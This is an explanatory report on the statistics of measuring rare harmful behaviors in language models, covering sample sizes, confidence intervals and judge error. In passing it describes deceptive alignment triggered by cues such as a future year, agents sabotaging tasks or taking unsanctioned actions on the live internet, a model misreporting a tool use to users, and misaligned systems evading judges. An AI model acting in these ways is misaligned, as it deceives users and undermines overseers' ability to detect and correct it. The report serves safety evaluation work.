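# The statistical cost of measuring rare harmful behaviors in language models

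## What counts as a rare failure, and what rate is being measured?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities. So the same question can get different answers. A model asked repeatedly to write a scam email may refuse a thousand times and then write one.

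Harmful behaviors in language models include lying to the user, helping with a dangerous request, and quietly sabotaging a task. Such a behavior is rare when it occurs so seldom that a safety test of a few hundred prompts will probably contain no example. Safety training is part of the reason these behaviors are rare. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as pushing undesirable responses toward the tails of the distribution of outputs. Better training therefore makes the remaining failures harder to count.

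### Rollouts, judges and average loss

A rollout is one complete output sampled from a model, either a single chatbot reply or the whole run of an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a code editor). A judge, such as a list of refusal phrases or a language model with a scoring rubric, decides whether a rollout counts as a failure. All judges make mistakes. The failure rate is the probability that a rollout shows the specified behavior, for stated inputs and sampling settings. Temperature is the most important setting here. At temperature 1, the software samples each token from the model's own probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token (greedy sampling), so the same input always gives the same output.

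The obvious way to estimate a failure rate is naive sampling, which means drawing $m$ ordinary rollouts, counting the $k$ failures, and reporting $k/m$. A model that fails once in 10,000 rollouts and receives a million queries a day, with one rollout per query, will produce about 100 failures daily, or one every 14 minutes. But a developer who checks 1,000 rollouts before release has roughly a 90% chance of seeing none. Rates in this range do occur in practice. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its internal monitoring had caught unauthorized actions by one of its models in fewer than 0.01% (1 in 10,000) of monitored completions. The true rate may be higher, since the monitoring may have missed some.

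Developers track a very different number during training, the average loss. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

the mean penalty the model receives for the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Every token supplies a measurement, so average loss is cheap to estimate. It is also nearly blind to rare failures. If a model's loss is worse by a full unit per token on one text in 10,000 (of equal length), the average moves by 0.0001. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from this gap: training for average-case performance can leave the probability of harmful tail events more or less uncontrolled.

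### Four different rates

Both the input that arrives and the output the model samples are random. Some researchers hold the output fixed and vary the input, others do the reverse, and their estimates are not interchangeable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) draws much the same distinctions in its survey of earlier work. Below, $D$ is a distribution of inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's distribution of outputs for input $x$, $M_0(x)$ is its single output at temperature 0, and $h(x,y)=1$ when the judge calls output $y$ a failure.

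With random inputs and a deterministic model, the failure rate is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\left[h(x, M_0(x)) = 1\right].$$

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out to estimate the rate of failure over inputs. In its experiments, the "failure" was a small transformer outputting one chosen token, on inputs assembled from randomly drawn tokens. The rate over inputs suits failures triggered by something in the input. The worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only when it concludes that it is. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling a million answers to a prompt dated 2026 would not reveal that failure. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution of inputs wide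 enough to give at least a small probability to anything that could occur in deployment. The Alignment Research Center adds that a deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for deployment, so its catastrophic failure rate should exceed an honest model's even if both are tiny.

Now fix the input and let only the output vary:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{y\sim M(x)}\left[h(x,y)=1\right].$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of the query $x$, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query risk. This measure suits jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer a request it should refuse, because the attacker controls the request and can send it again.

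In deployment both things vary, and the failure rate is the average of the elicitation probabilities, weighted by how often users send each input:

$$r = \Pr_{x\sim D,\; y\sim M(x)}\left[h(x,y)=1\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[p(x)\right].$$

The 1 in 10,000 in the running example is a rate of this type. Such a rate is the natural measure for everyday deception and for sabotage by agents in ordinary use, where nobody is looking for the failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured such rates on real ChatGPT traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using a language model as judge. One of their categories is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action to the user as a search. GPT-5.4 did this in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns, about 1 in 2,800. The denominator matters because a rate per turn is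 lower than a rate per conversation or per agent run whenever the longer unit contains several chances to fail.

What remains is the chance of at least one failure in $n$ uses, which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk. For $n$ queries with one output each it is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr),$$

and for $n$ independent attempts at one query it becomes $1-(1-p)^n$. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, work through a case with $p=0.01$: one attempt succeeds 1% of the time, 90 attempts about 60% of the time, and the model is no weaker on any single attempt. Aggregate risk is the right quantity for a persistent jailbreaker. It is also right for sabotage or deception severe enough that the first instance does the damage.

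In the running example, aggregate risk is about 1% over 100 fresh queries, 63% over 10,000, and practically 100% over a day. Aggregate risk is different from the expected number of failures, $nr$. The two are nearly equal while $nr$ is far below 1, but they diverge as $nr$ grows. Angell and colleagues equate them in a footnote for a million queries at a rate of one in a million, but there the expected count is 1 and the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

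Two models with the same deployment rate can behave differently when someone repeats a query. Suppose both fail at the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000. Model A always fails on one query in 10,000 and never on the others, while model B has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 on every query. Both produce about 100 failures a day, and a tester who draws one output per query cannot tell them apart. If the tester instead picks one query at random and sends it 10,000 times, model B will fail at least once with probability 63%, and model A with probability 0.01%. At temperature 0, model A still fails on one query in 10,000, but model B most likely never fails.

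In real models, the probability of eliciting a harmful response differs enormously from query to query. For this reason, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats fresh harmful prompts and repeated attempts on one prompt as separate cases. It assumes that the probability of success on each attempt varies across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. Under that assumption, the chance of seeing no harmful response across $n$ fresh prompts falls exponentially in $n$. The chance of seeing none in $n$ attempts on a single prompt falls only as a power of $n$, because some prompts have a success probability very close to zero.

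The attack success rate, the usual headline number in jailbreak research, mixes these quantities. Nguyen and colleagues point out that it is commonly the fraction of requests for which a judge counts at least one of up to $K$ responses as a success. This fraction is not the probability that a given response is harmful. They sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one response per request, the attack success rate was 0% under every judge they used. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under a keyword judge and 50% under a language-model judge, and some of the "successes" were incoherent or off-topic.

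### The same question ten thousand times

Angell and colleagues ran the repeated-sampling experiment at a much larger scale. They took 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, and used them as written, with no jailbreak. One query was how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. Five open models with safety training answered each query once with greedy sampling and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A small language model trained for the purpose scored every response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

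| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, that is a rise from one query to 56. The right-hand column counts a query if even one of its 10,000 responses is bad, so the query's elicitation probability may be around 1 in 10,000 or even lower. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore the share of queries that produced at least one bad response, not the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests. The order of the models also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample counts and less safe beyond about 1,000 samples per query.

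Two features of the design somewhat inflate the contrast. First, the columns differ in temperature as well as in the number of draws, although Angell and colleagues also found that the share of affected queries climbs steadily as samples accumulate at temperature 1. Second, the judge can err on any of the 10,000 draws for each query. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of queries as broken even if every response were harmless. Only 17.9% of Olmo's queries were affected, however, so the judge's false-positive rate on Olmo's answers can hardly exceed 2 in 100,000, if its errors spread evenly over the queries. At a similar error rate on the other models, false positives could not explain most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

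It is less clear how far the numbers apply to frontier systems. The percentages describe five small open models, and the experiment did not cover reasoning models, multi-turn conversations, or agents. For any model that samples its outputs, though, it seems likely that a refusal in one sample is weak evidence about the next 10,000.

### Why such low rates matter

Rare failures matter partly because deployed models handle so many queries. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Wu and Hilton observe that a system may also receive many more inputs in deployment than in training, so a behavior can be too rare for training to suppress and still occur in use.

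A hundred flattering answers a day among a million would be tolerable because each failure is minor. The Alignment Research Center reserves the word "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as an engineering assistant proposing a design that causes large-scale harm. For these failures, the standard is the aggregate risk across all queries. At a million queries a day, keeping the chance of even one such event below 1% over a year requires a failure rate under about 1 in 36 billion. No pre-release test by naive sampling comes close to measuring a rate that low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its own method, which replays past conversations with a new model, at about 1 in 200,000 messages.

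A failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs, which changes over time. Suppose all the failures in the running example come from one type of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries. If a jailbreak spreads and that share rises to 1 in 100, daily failures go from 100 to 10,000 with no change to the model. The mix can also shift without hostile intent, as when users bring new tasks to a more capable model or a new tool. Wu and Hilton also point to goal misgeneralization, where a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in unfamiliar situations.

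Rewording a query can change the estimated probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 StrongREJECT queries, without trying to make them adversarial. They then estimated the probability that each version would elicit a harmful output, using a method that needs far fewer samples than naive sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in 8 million in the original wording to 28% in the worst of its 25 paraphrases, so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. The estimate for the original wording is far too small to confirm with 10,000 draws, but ordinary sampling did support the high estimates, since the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful outputs after fewer samples.

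## How many samples does a rare failure need, compared with average loss?

In the running example, the model fails on average once in 10,000 rollouts. A test of 10,000 rollouts has a 37% chance of showing no failures and a 26% chance of showing two or more, so the estimated failure rate could easily be zero or at least double the true rate. A usable estimate takes more rollouts, and a short derivation shows how many.

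### The error of a counted rate

Suppose each of $n$ rollouts fails independently with probability $p$. Score a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. The variance of one score is $p(1-p)$, and averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is therefore

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for any evaluation with 0-or-1 scores, and recommends printing the standard error beneath every reported result. For a rare failure, the error relative to the rate is more informative:

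$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

The quantity $np$ is the expected number of failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures are observed. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or a million rollouts at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A 95% confidence interval (a range built so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments) would then extend about 20% either way. Narrowing it to 10% either way requires 384 failures, or 3.8 million rollouts.

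Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, say it takes around a million samples to reliably estimate a probability near 1 in 100,000. That would yield about ten failures and a relative error of 32%, which is enough to establish little more than the order of magnitude. Wu and Hilton needed reference values for output probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, so they ran $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs through each of their small transformers. They could expect about 43,000 occurrences at the top of that range, with a relative error of 0.5%, but only four at the bottom, with an error of nearly 50%. This was feasible only because the models had at most four layers and each sample required a single next-token prediction.

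Angell and colleagues sampled 3.1 million full responses per model, with 10,000 draws per query. But a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 produces only one failure on average in those draws, so the relative error in its estimated probability is about 100%. The raw counts therefore cannot rank the queries with the lowest elicitation probabilities.

### A million tokens spent on loss

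Suppose we have a budget of one million tokens, and the loss per token has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 3. (These are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.) If the tokens were independent, the standard error of the average loss would be $3/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.003$, or about 0.12% of the mean.

The same million tokens make 2,000 rollouts of 500 tokens each. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance of seeing none, which gives an estimate of zero. The smallest possible nonzero estimate, from a single failure, is 1 in 2,000, five times the true rate. The relative error is 224%, compared with 0.12% for the loss.

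The gap arises because the failure rate needs more observations and each observation takes more tokens. For any average of $N$ independent observations with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared relative error is $(\sigma/\mu)^2/N$. The value of $(\sigma/\mu)^2$ is 1.44 for the loss and about 10,000 for a failure at 1 in 10,000, so the failure rate needs roughly 7,000 times as many observations for the same relative error. Each of those observations is a rollout of 500 tokens, while each loss observation is a single token, so the failure rate needs about 3.5 million times as many tokens in total. A 10% relative error takes 144 tokens for the loss and 500 million for the failure rate. The difference in computing time is probably larger still, because a model can score all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but must generate a rollout one token after another.

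This conclusion hardly depends on the assumed numbers. Doubling the standard deviation would raise the error on the loss from 0.12% to 0.24%. Correlation between tokens in the same document is a more serious problem, since a text on an obscure subject may be hard to predict from start to finish. Miller studied this kind of grouping in evaluation scores, not token losses, and found that standard errors could be three times too small when many questions shared a passage. A similar correction here would raise the original 0.12% to about 0.37%. In the worst case, every token in a 1,000-token document would carry the same information, leaving 1,000 independent observations and an error of 3.8%, still far below the 224% error on the failure rate. Rollouts from related prompts are also correlated, so the failure rate needs a similar correction.

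Average loss also has no sampling noise from the model's outputs, because it is computed directly from the model's probabilities. Miller advises evaluators to do the same where possible, using the model's probability for the correct answer instead of sampling an answer and grading it. In his example, with question difficulty spread evenly between 0 and 1, this removes two thirds of the variance. A harmful response has no equivalent shortcut, because a model can word it in an astronomical number of ways and its total probability is the sum over all of them.

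### When the test shows no failures

When a test shows no failures, the standard error formula is useless: with an observed rate of 0, it gives an error of 0. The probability of a clean test is more helpful. If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent rollouts all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

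because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Any rate above this bound would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. The bound is not an estimate, and the true rate may be a thousand times lower.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites its use in medicine. Eypasch and colleagues urged surgeons in 1995 to report upper bounds for complications that had not yet occurred, and Jovanovic and Zalenski recommended the rule for emergency medicine in 1997.

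Self-driving cars are a well-known example. In its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, the American research organization RAND asked whether test-driving could establish that autonomous vehicles are as safe as human drivers. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 they had 32,719 road deaths, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND's researchers calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence. This figure comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% either way takes much more driving, about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires 96 deaths.

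For a language model, 1,000 clean rollouts put the failure rate below 0.3%, a bound thirty times the running example's true rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean rollouts. Showing that a model meets the standard for catastrophic failures, a rate under 1 in 36 billion, would take about 110 billion clean rollouts, or 300 years of traffic at a million queries a day.

A model also has to be considerably better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) examines a rule that accepts a 1% bound after 299 consecutive trials without an event. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, the chance of passing is only 22%. Likewise, a model needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 134,000 to have an 80% chance of completing 30,000 rollouts without a failure.

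Testers usually look for several harmful behaviors at once. If they specify twenty in advance and see none, they can apply the rule once, to the event "any of the twenty", and the bound of $3/n$ then covers each behavior. If some of the twenty did appear, a joint statement about the rest has to allow for the number of behaviors examined. A simple correction divides the 5% error allowance equally among the twenty, which raises the bound for each behavior that did not appear to about $6/n$.

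#### Clean tests of a task in stages

Sabotage by an agent may require a chain of successful steps, and a tester can start the agent at each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give the example of a four-step task in which an agent fails all ten attempts at each step. If the agent's chance of success were about 8.8% per step, it would fail all forty attempts with a probability of 2.5%, so the results cannot rule out a success rate that high (at 97.5% confidence). At that rate, the agent would complete the whole task with a probability of about 0.006%.

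How quickly the risk grows depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the forty clean attempts are enough to bound its chance of finishing below 1% for 169 further attempts. If it keeps its progress, they are enough to do so for only 10 further attempts.

Testing whole campaigns directly would take 368 clean ones to support the same 1% bound, far more than testing steps separately. But testing steps separately assumes, without checking, that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in deployment than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of an agent that violates this assumption. It succeeds at every step in a small fraction $r$ of campaigns and at none in the rest. Each step then succeeds with probability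 $r$ when tested alone, but a two-step task also succeeds with probability $r$, whereas the calculation that assumes independence gives $r^2$. An agent that decides at the outset whether to sabotage a task would behave much like this.

### Absolute accuracy is cheap

The sample sizes above are large because the error must be small relative to the rate. For a given absolute error, rare failures need the fewest samples. With 2,000 rollouts, the standard error is 0.02 percentage points for a rate near 1 in 10,000 and 1.1 points for a benchmark score near 50%.

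A developer who only needs to know that the failure rate is under 1% needs about 300 rollouts with no failures, or 150,000 tokens at 500 tokens each. A model that fails once in 10,000 rollouts would pass this test 97% of the time. If the test allows one failure, the same bound takes about 470 rollouts. A team could run either test on every version of a model.

Whether a 1% bound is useful depends on how many queries the model will receive and how much harm each failure does. For an internal tool that answers 50 questions a day, the bound means at most one failure every two days on average, which may be acceptable if the failures are minor. At a million queries a day, it allows 10,000 failures a day. A developer who can tolerate only 100 failures a day at that volume needs to distinguish rates around 1 in 10,000 from rates several times higher, so the estimate must again be accurate relative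 to the rate itself. The number of rollouts needed for a useful bound therefore grows with the number of users, even if the model stays the same.

### Choosing an interval

Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors, according to Executive Gov. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, goes further and recommends explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a benchmark score. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that computes intervals and significance tests from an evaluation's per-item results.

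Miller's default interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which relies on the central limit theorem (averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 questions, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. With no observed failures, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, and with one, two or three, its lower end is negative.

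The threshold of a few hundred data points is too low for rare failures, though, because the bell curve is a good approximation only when the number of failures is reasonably large. Even with 10,000 rollouts, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves a 37% chance of observing no failures, which gives an interval of zero width.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, usually called the exact interval, avoids the bell curve altogether. For $k$ failures in $n$ rollouts, its 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

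$$\Pr[X \ge k \mid p_L] = 0.025, \qquad \Pr[X \le k \mid p_U] = 0.025,$$

where $X$ is the number of failures in $n$ independent rollouts. One failure in 10,000 gives an interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, a range of more than 200-fold. (When $k$ is zero, the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is about $3.7/n$, not $3/n$, because the two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail.)

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. This advice is sensible for ordinary benchmarks, and their simulations support it, but the simulations drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so they included almost no rare events.

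Both recommendations have problems at the rates relevant here. If a model fails once in 10,000 rollouts on average, a test of 1,700 rollouts has about a 16% chance of producing at least one failure. Whenever it does, the 95% Wilson interval lies entirely above the true rate, so the interval misses the true rate about three times as often as the intended 5%. The uniform prior assigns a probability of only 1 in 10,000 to failure rates below 1 in 10,000. After 1,000 rollouts without a failure, that probability is still under 10%, mostly because of the prior. When a test produces few or no failures, the exact interval seems the safer default, and its extra width is acceptable.

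### Telling two models apart

Developers often care less about a failure rate than about whether a change to the model has lowered it. Suppose that the old model fails at rate $p_1$, the new one at $p_2$, and each produces $n$ independent rollouts. The variance of the difference between the two estimates is

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}.$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For it to do so 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap has to be larger still, by another 0.84 standard errors. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

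$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With $p_1$ at 1 in 10,000 and $p_2$ at half that, $n$ is about 470,000 rollouts per model, or 940,000 in total. The old model would produce 47 failures on average and the new one 23 or 24. The number of rollouts is inversely proportional to the failure rate, as it is for the other tasks:

| Failure rate | Rollouts for 10% relative error | Clean rollouts to bound the rate at this level | Rollouts per model to detect a halving |
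| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3 million | 47 million |

Halving a failure rate is a large improvement, and smaller ones take more rollouts to detect. Detecting a 20% reduction from 1 in 10,000 takes about 3.5 million rollouts per model, and a 10% reduction takes about 15 million. By contrast, Miller's example of an ordinary benchmark comparison needs 969 questions to detect a gap of three percentage points, which is 600 times the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. (The example uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between the models, but the correlation assumed in it implies 1/12, which would lower the requirement to about 730.)

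In a smaller test, with 10,000 rollouts per model, the better model shows fewer failures only 47% of the time. The two models tie 35% of the time, and the worse model looks safer the other 18%. Using these counts to pick the best of many candidates would add further error.

#### Why pairing helps loss more

Evaluators can often reduce the number of samples needed to compare two models by giving both the same inputs and analyzing the difference in scores on each one. If the models' scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $N$ inputs is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/N$. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so $\rho$ tends to be positive, and Miller calls the resulting reduction in variance "free".

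Measuring two versions of a model on the same text can make the estimated difference in their loss much more precise. Both versions will have low loss on a common phrase and high loss on an unfamiliar surname, so their losses should be highly correlated. With the figures assumed earlier and separate texts of a million tokens, the standard error of the difference is 0.0042. With one shared text of that length and an assumed correlation of 0.95, it falls to about 0.0009. This is useful because developers care about differences in loss that are far smaller than the loss itself.

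Pairing the two models' scores on the same inputs helps much less for rare failures than for average loss, because almost every pair is 0 and 0 and gives no evidence about which model is better. In the most favorable case, failures depend only on the input, and the new model fails on exactly half of the inputs where the old one failed. Pairing then cuts the requirement by a factor of three, from 470,000 rollouts per model to about 157,000.

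When outputs are random, pairing barely reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose all the failures come from 1% of inputs, on which the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%. The overall rates are again 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000. Even on the risky inputs, both models will rarely fail together, so pairing lowers the variance by less than 1%. Pairing would make much difference only if both models were very likely to fail on the same few inputs.

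### Intervals for published safety results

Safety evaluations often use a few hundred cases at most. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's state, included 360 safety cases, and human raters found that 13 failed to meet a minimum safety standard. The failure rate is 3.6%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. With 13 failures, the relative error is approximately $1/\sqrt{13}$, or 28%.

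The comparison between two versions of the system is less informative. The models failed in 6 of 72 cases with added instructions for adapting to the user, and in 1 of 72 without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, which includes zero. Fisher's exact test, which does not depend on the bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.116, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 12% of the time if the two versions were equally safe. *PresenceBench* treats the result as a hypothesis for further study, which seems right.

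For the same counts, the bell-curve formula gives a gap of 1.96 standard errors, right at the threshold for significance, while the exact test gives a result that is not close to significant. If the true rates were 6 in 72 and 1 in 72, the sample-size formula gives a requirement of about 147 cases per version, twice the number in the study.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its *Incident Report* in August 2026. The report covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. That is a rate of 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 4.0% to 14.6% if we treat the runs as independent. The investigators counted 19 separate actions, but the run is the right unit here because one run can contain several.

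The pooled rate hides a difference between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 affected runs.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

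Fisher's exact test on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone would be an unlikely explanation if the runs were independent. But they were not independent, because AISI traced most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than these intervals, though we can't tell how much wider from the counts alone.

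The rates are also specific to the test conditions. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block misuse, and some task prompts were misconfigured. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings. More runs of the same exercise would narrow the intervals but would not answer that question.

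## What do judge errors, related prompts and training seeds add to the cost?

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the judge never makes a mistake and that rollouts fail independently. When failures are rare, even small departures from these assumptions can multiply the required sample size. Rollouts from a single trained model, however many there are, can't show whether a training method lowers the failure rate.

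### False positives

Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it flags a real failure, and let $f$ be its false-positive rate, the probability that it flags a harmless rollout. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge flags rollouts at the rate

$$q = sp + f(1-p).$$

Suppose the model fails once in 10,000 rollouts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A million rollouts then contain 100 real failures on average. The judge flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless rollouts. The observed rate is 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged rollouts are real failures.

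The usual validation statistics can hide this problem. The judge agrees with a perfect human labeler on 99.9% of these rollouts, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99.99%. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it is only 0.15. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared two ways of judging the same responses and found a similar pattern. With a safety prompt that made harmful responses extremely rare, raw agreement was high but kappa was lower.

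A kappa from a benchmark where failures are common is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge performs when they are rare. According to *Just Ask Jev* (2026), the human-labeled set released with StrongREJECT has 1,361 responses, 291 of them harmful. The judge in the example would have a kappa of 0.93 on a set with that proportion of harmful responses. The set is also too small to establish a low false-positive rate. By the rule of three, a judge that made no mistakes on the 1,070 harmless responses could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.28%, which is 28 times the failure rate in the running example.

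### Correcting the count or reviewing the flags

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the equation above for $p$:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q - \hat f}{\hat s - \hat f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges, estimating $s$ and $f$ from responses that humans have labeled. With $n$ rollouts, $m_0$ labeled harmless responses and $m_1$ labeled failures, the variance is approximately

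$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right].$$

The first term comes from the rollouts and the other two from the human labels. If the judge's error rates were known, a 10% relative error in the running example would take 13.5 million rollouts, compared with one million for a perfect judge, because the false positives add noise. The middle term is a bigger problem, because bringing it alone down to the same size takes another 12.4 million human-labeled harmless responses. With only 10,000 such responses, the corrected failure rate is negative about 42% of the time, even with unlimited rollouts.

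*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, meaning that $s-f$ is small. The judge here is strong by that measure, with $s-f$ at about 0.9, but the correction still fails because the false-positive rate is ten times the failure rate.

Having people read the flagged rollouts is much cheaper. The table gives the cost of reaching a 10% relative error with each method, assuming that human labels are always right and, in the last row, that the judge's sensitivity is known.

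| Method | Rollouts | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans label every rollout | 1 million | 1 million |
| Judge counts, with the correction | 27 million | 25 million |
| Judge flags, humans read the flags | 1.1 million | 1,200 |

Lee and colleagues show that the correction can beat human-only evaluation in some conditions, but these are evidently not among them.

Reading the flagged rollouts doesn't reveal the failures that the judge misses. These misses are also rare, with about ten in a million rollouts, all among the 999,000 that the judge didn't flag. A reviewer who reads 1,000 unflagged rollouts at random has a 1% chance of finding any. If the reviewer finds none, the upper bound on misses is still 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million.

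Testing the judge on failures from another source takes far fewer labels. If the judge catches 45 of 50 known failures, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 78% to 97%, which is good enough for most purposes. But the known failures may be easier to recognize than the ones the model produces unprompted. This is a particular concern for deception and sabotage, where Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade the judge.

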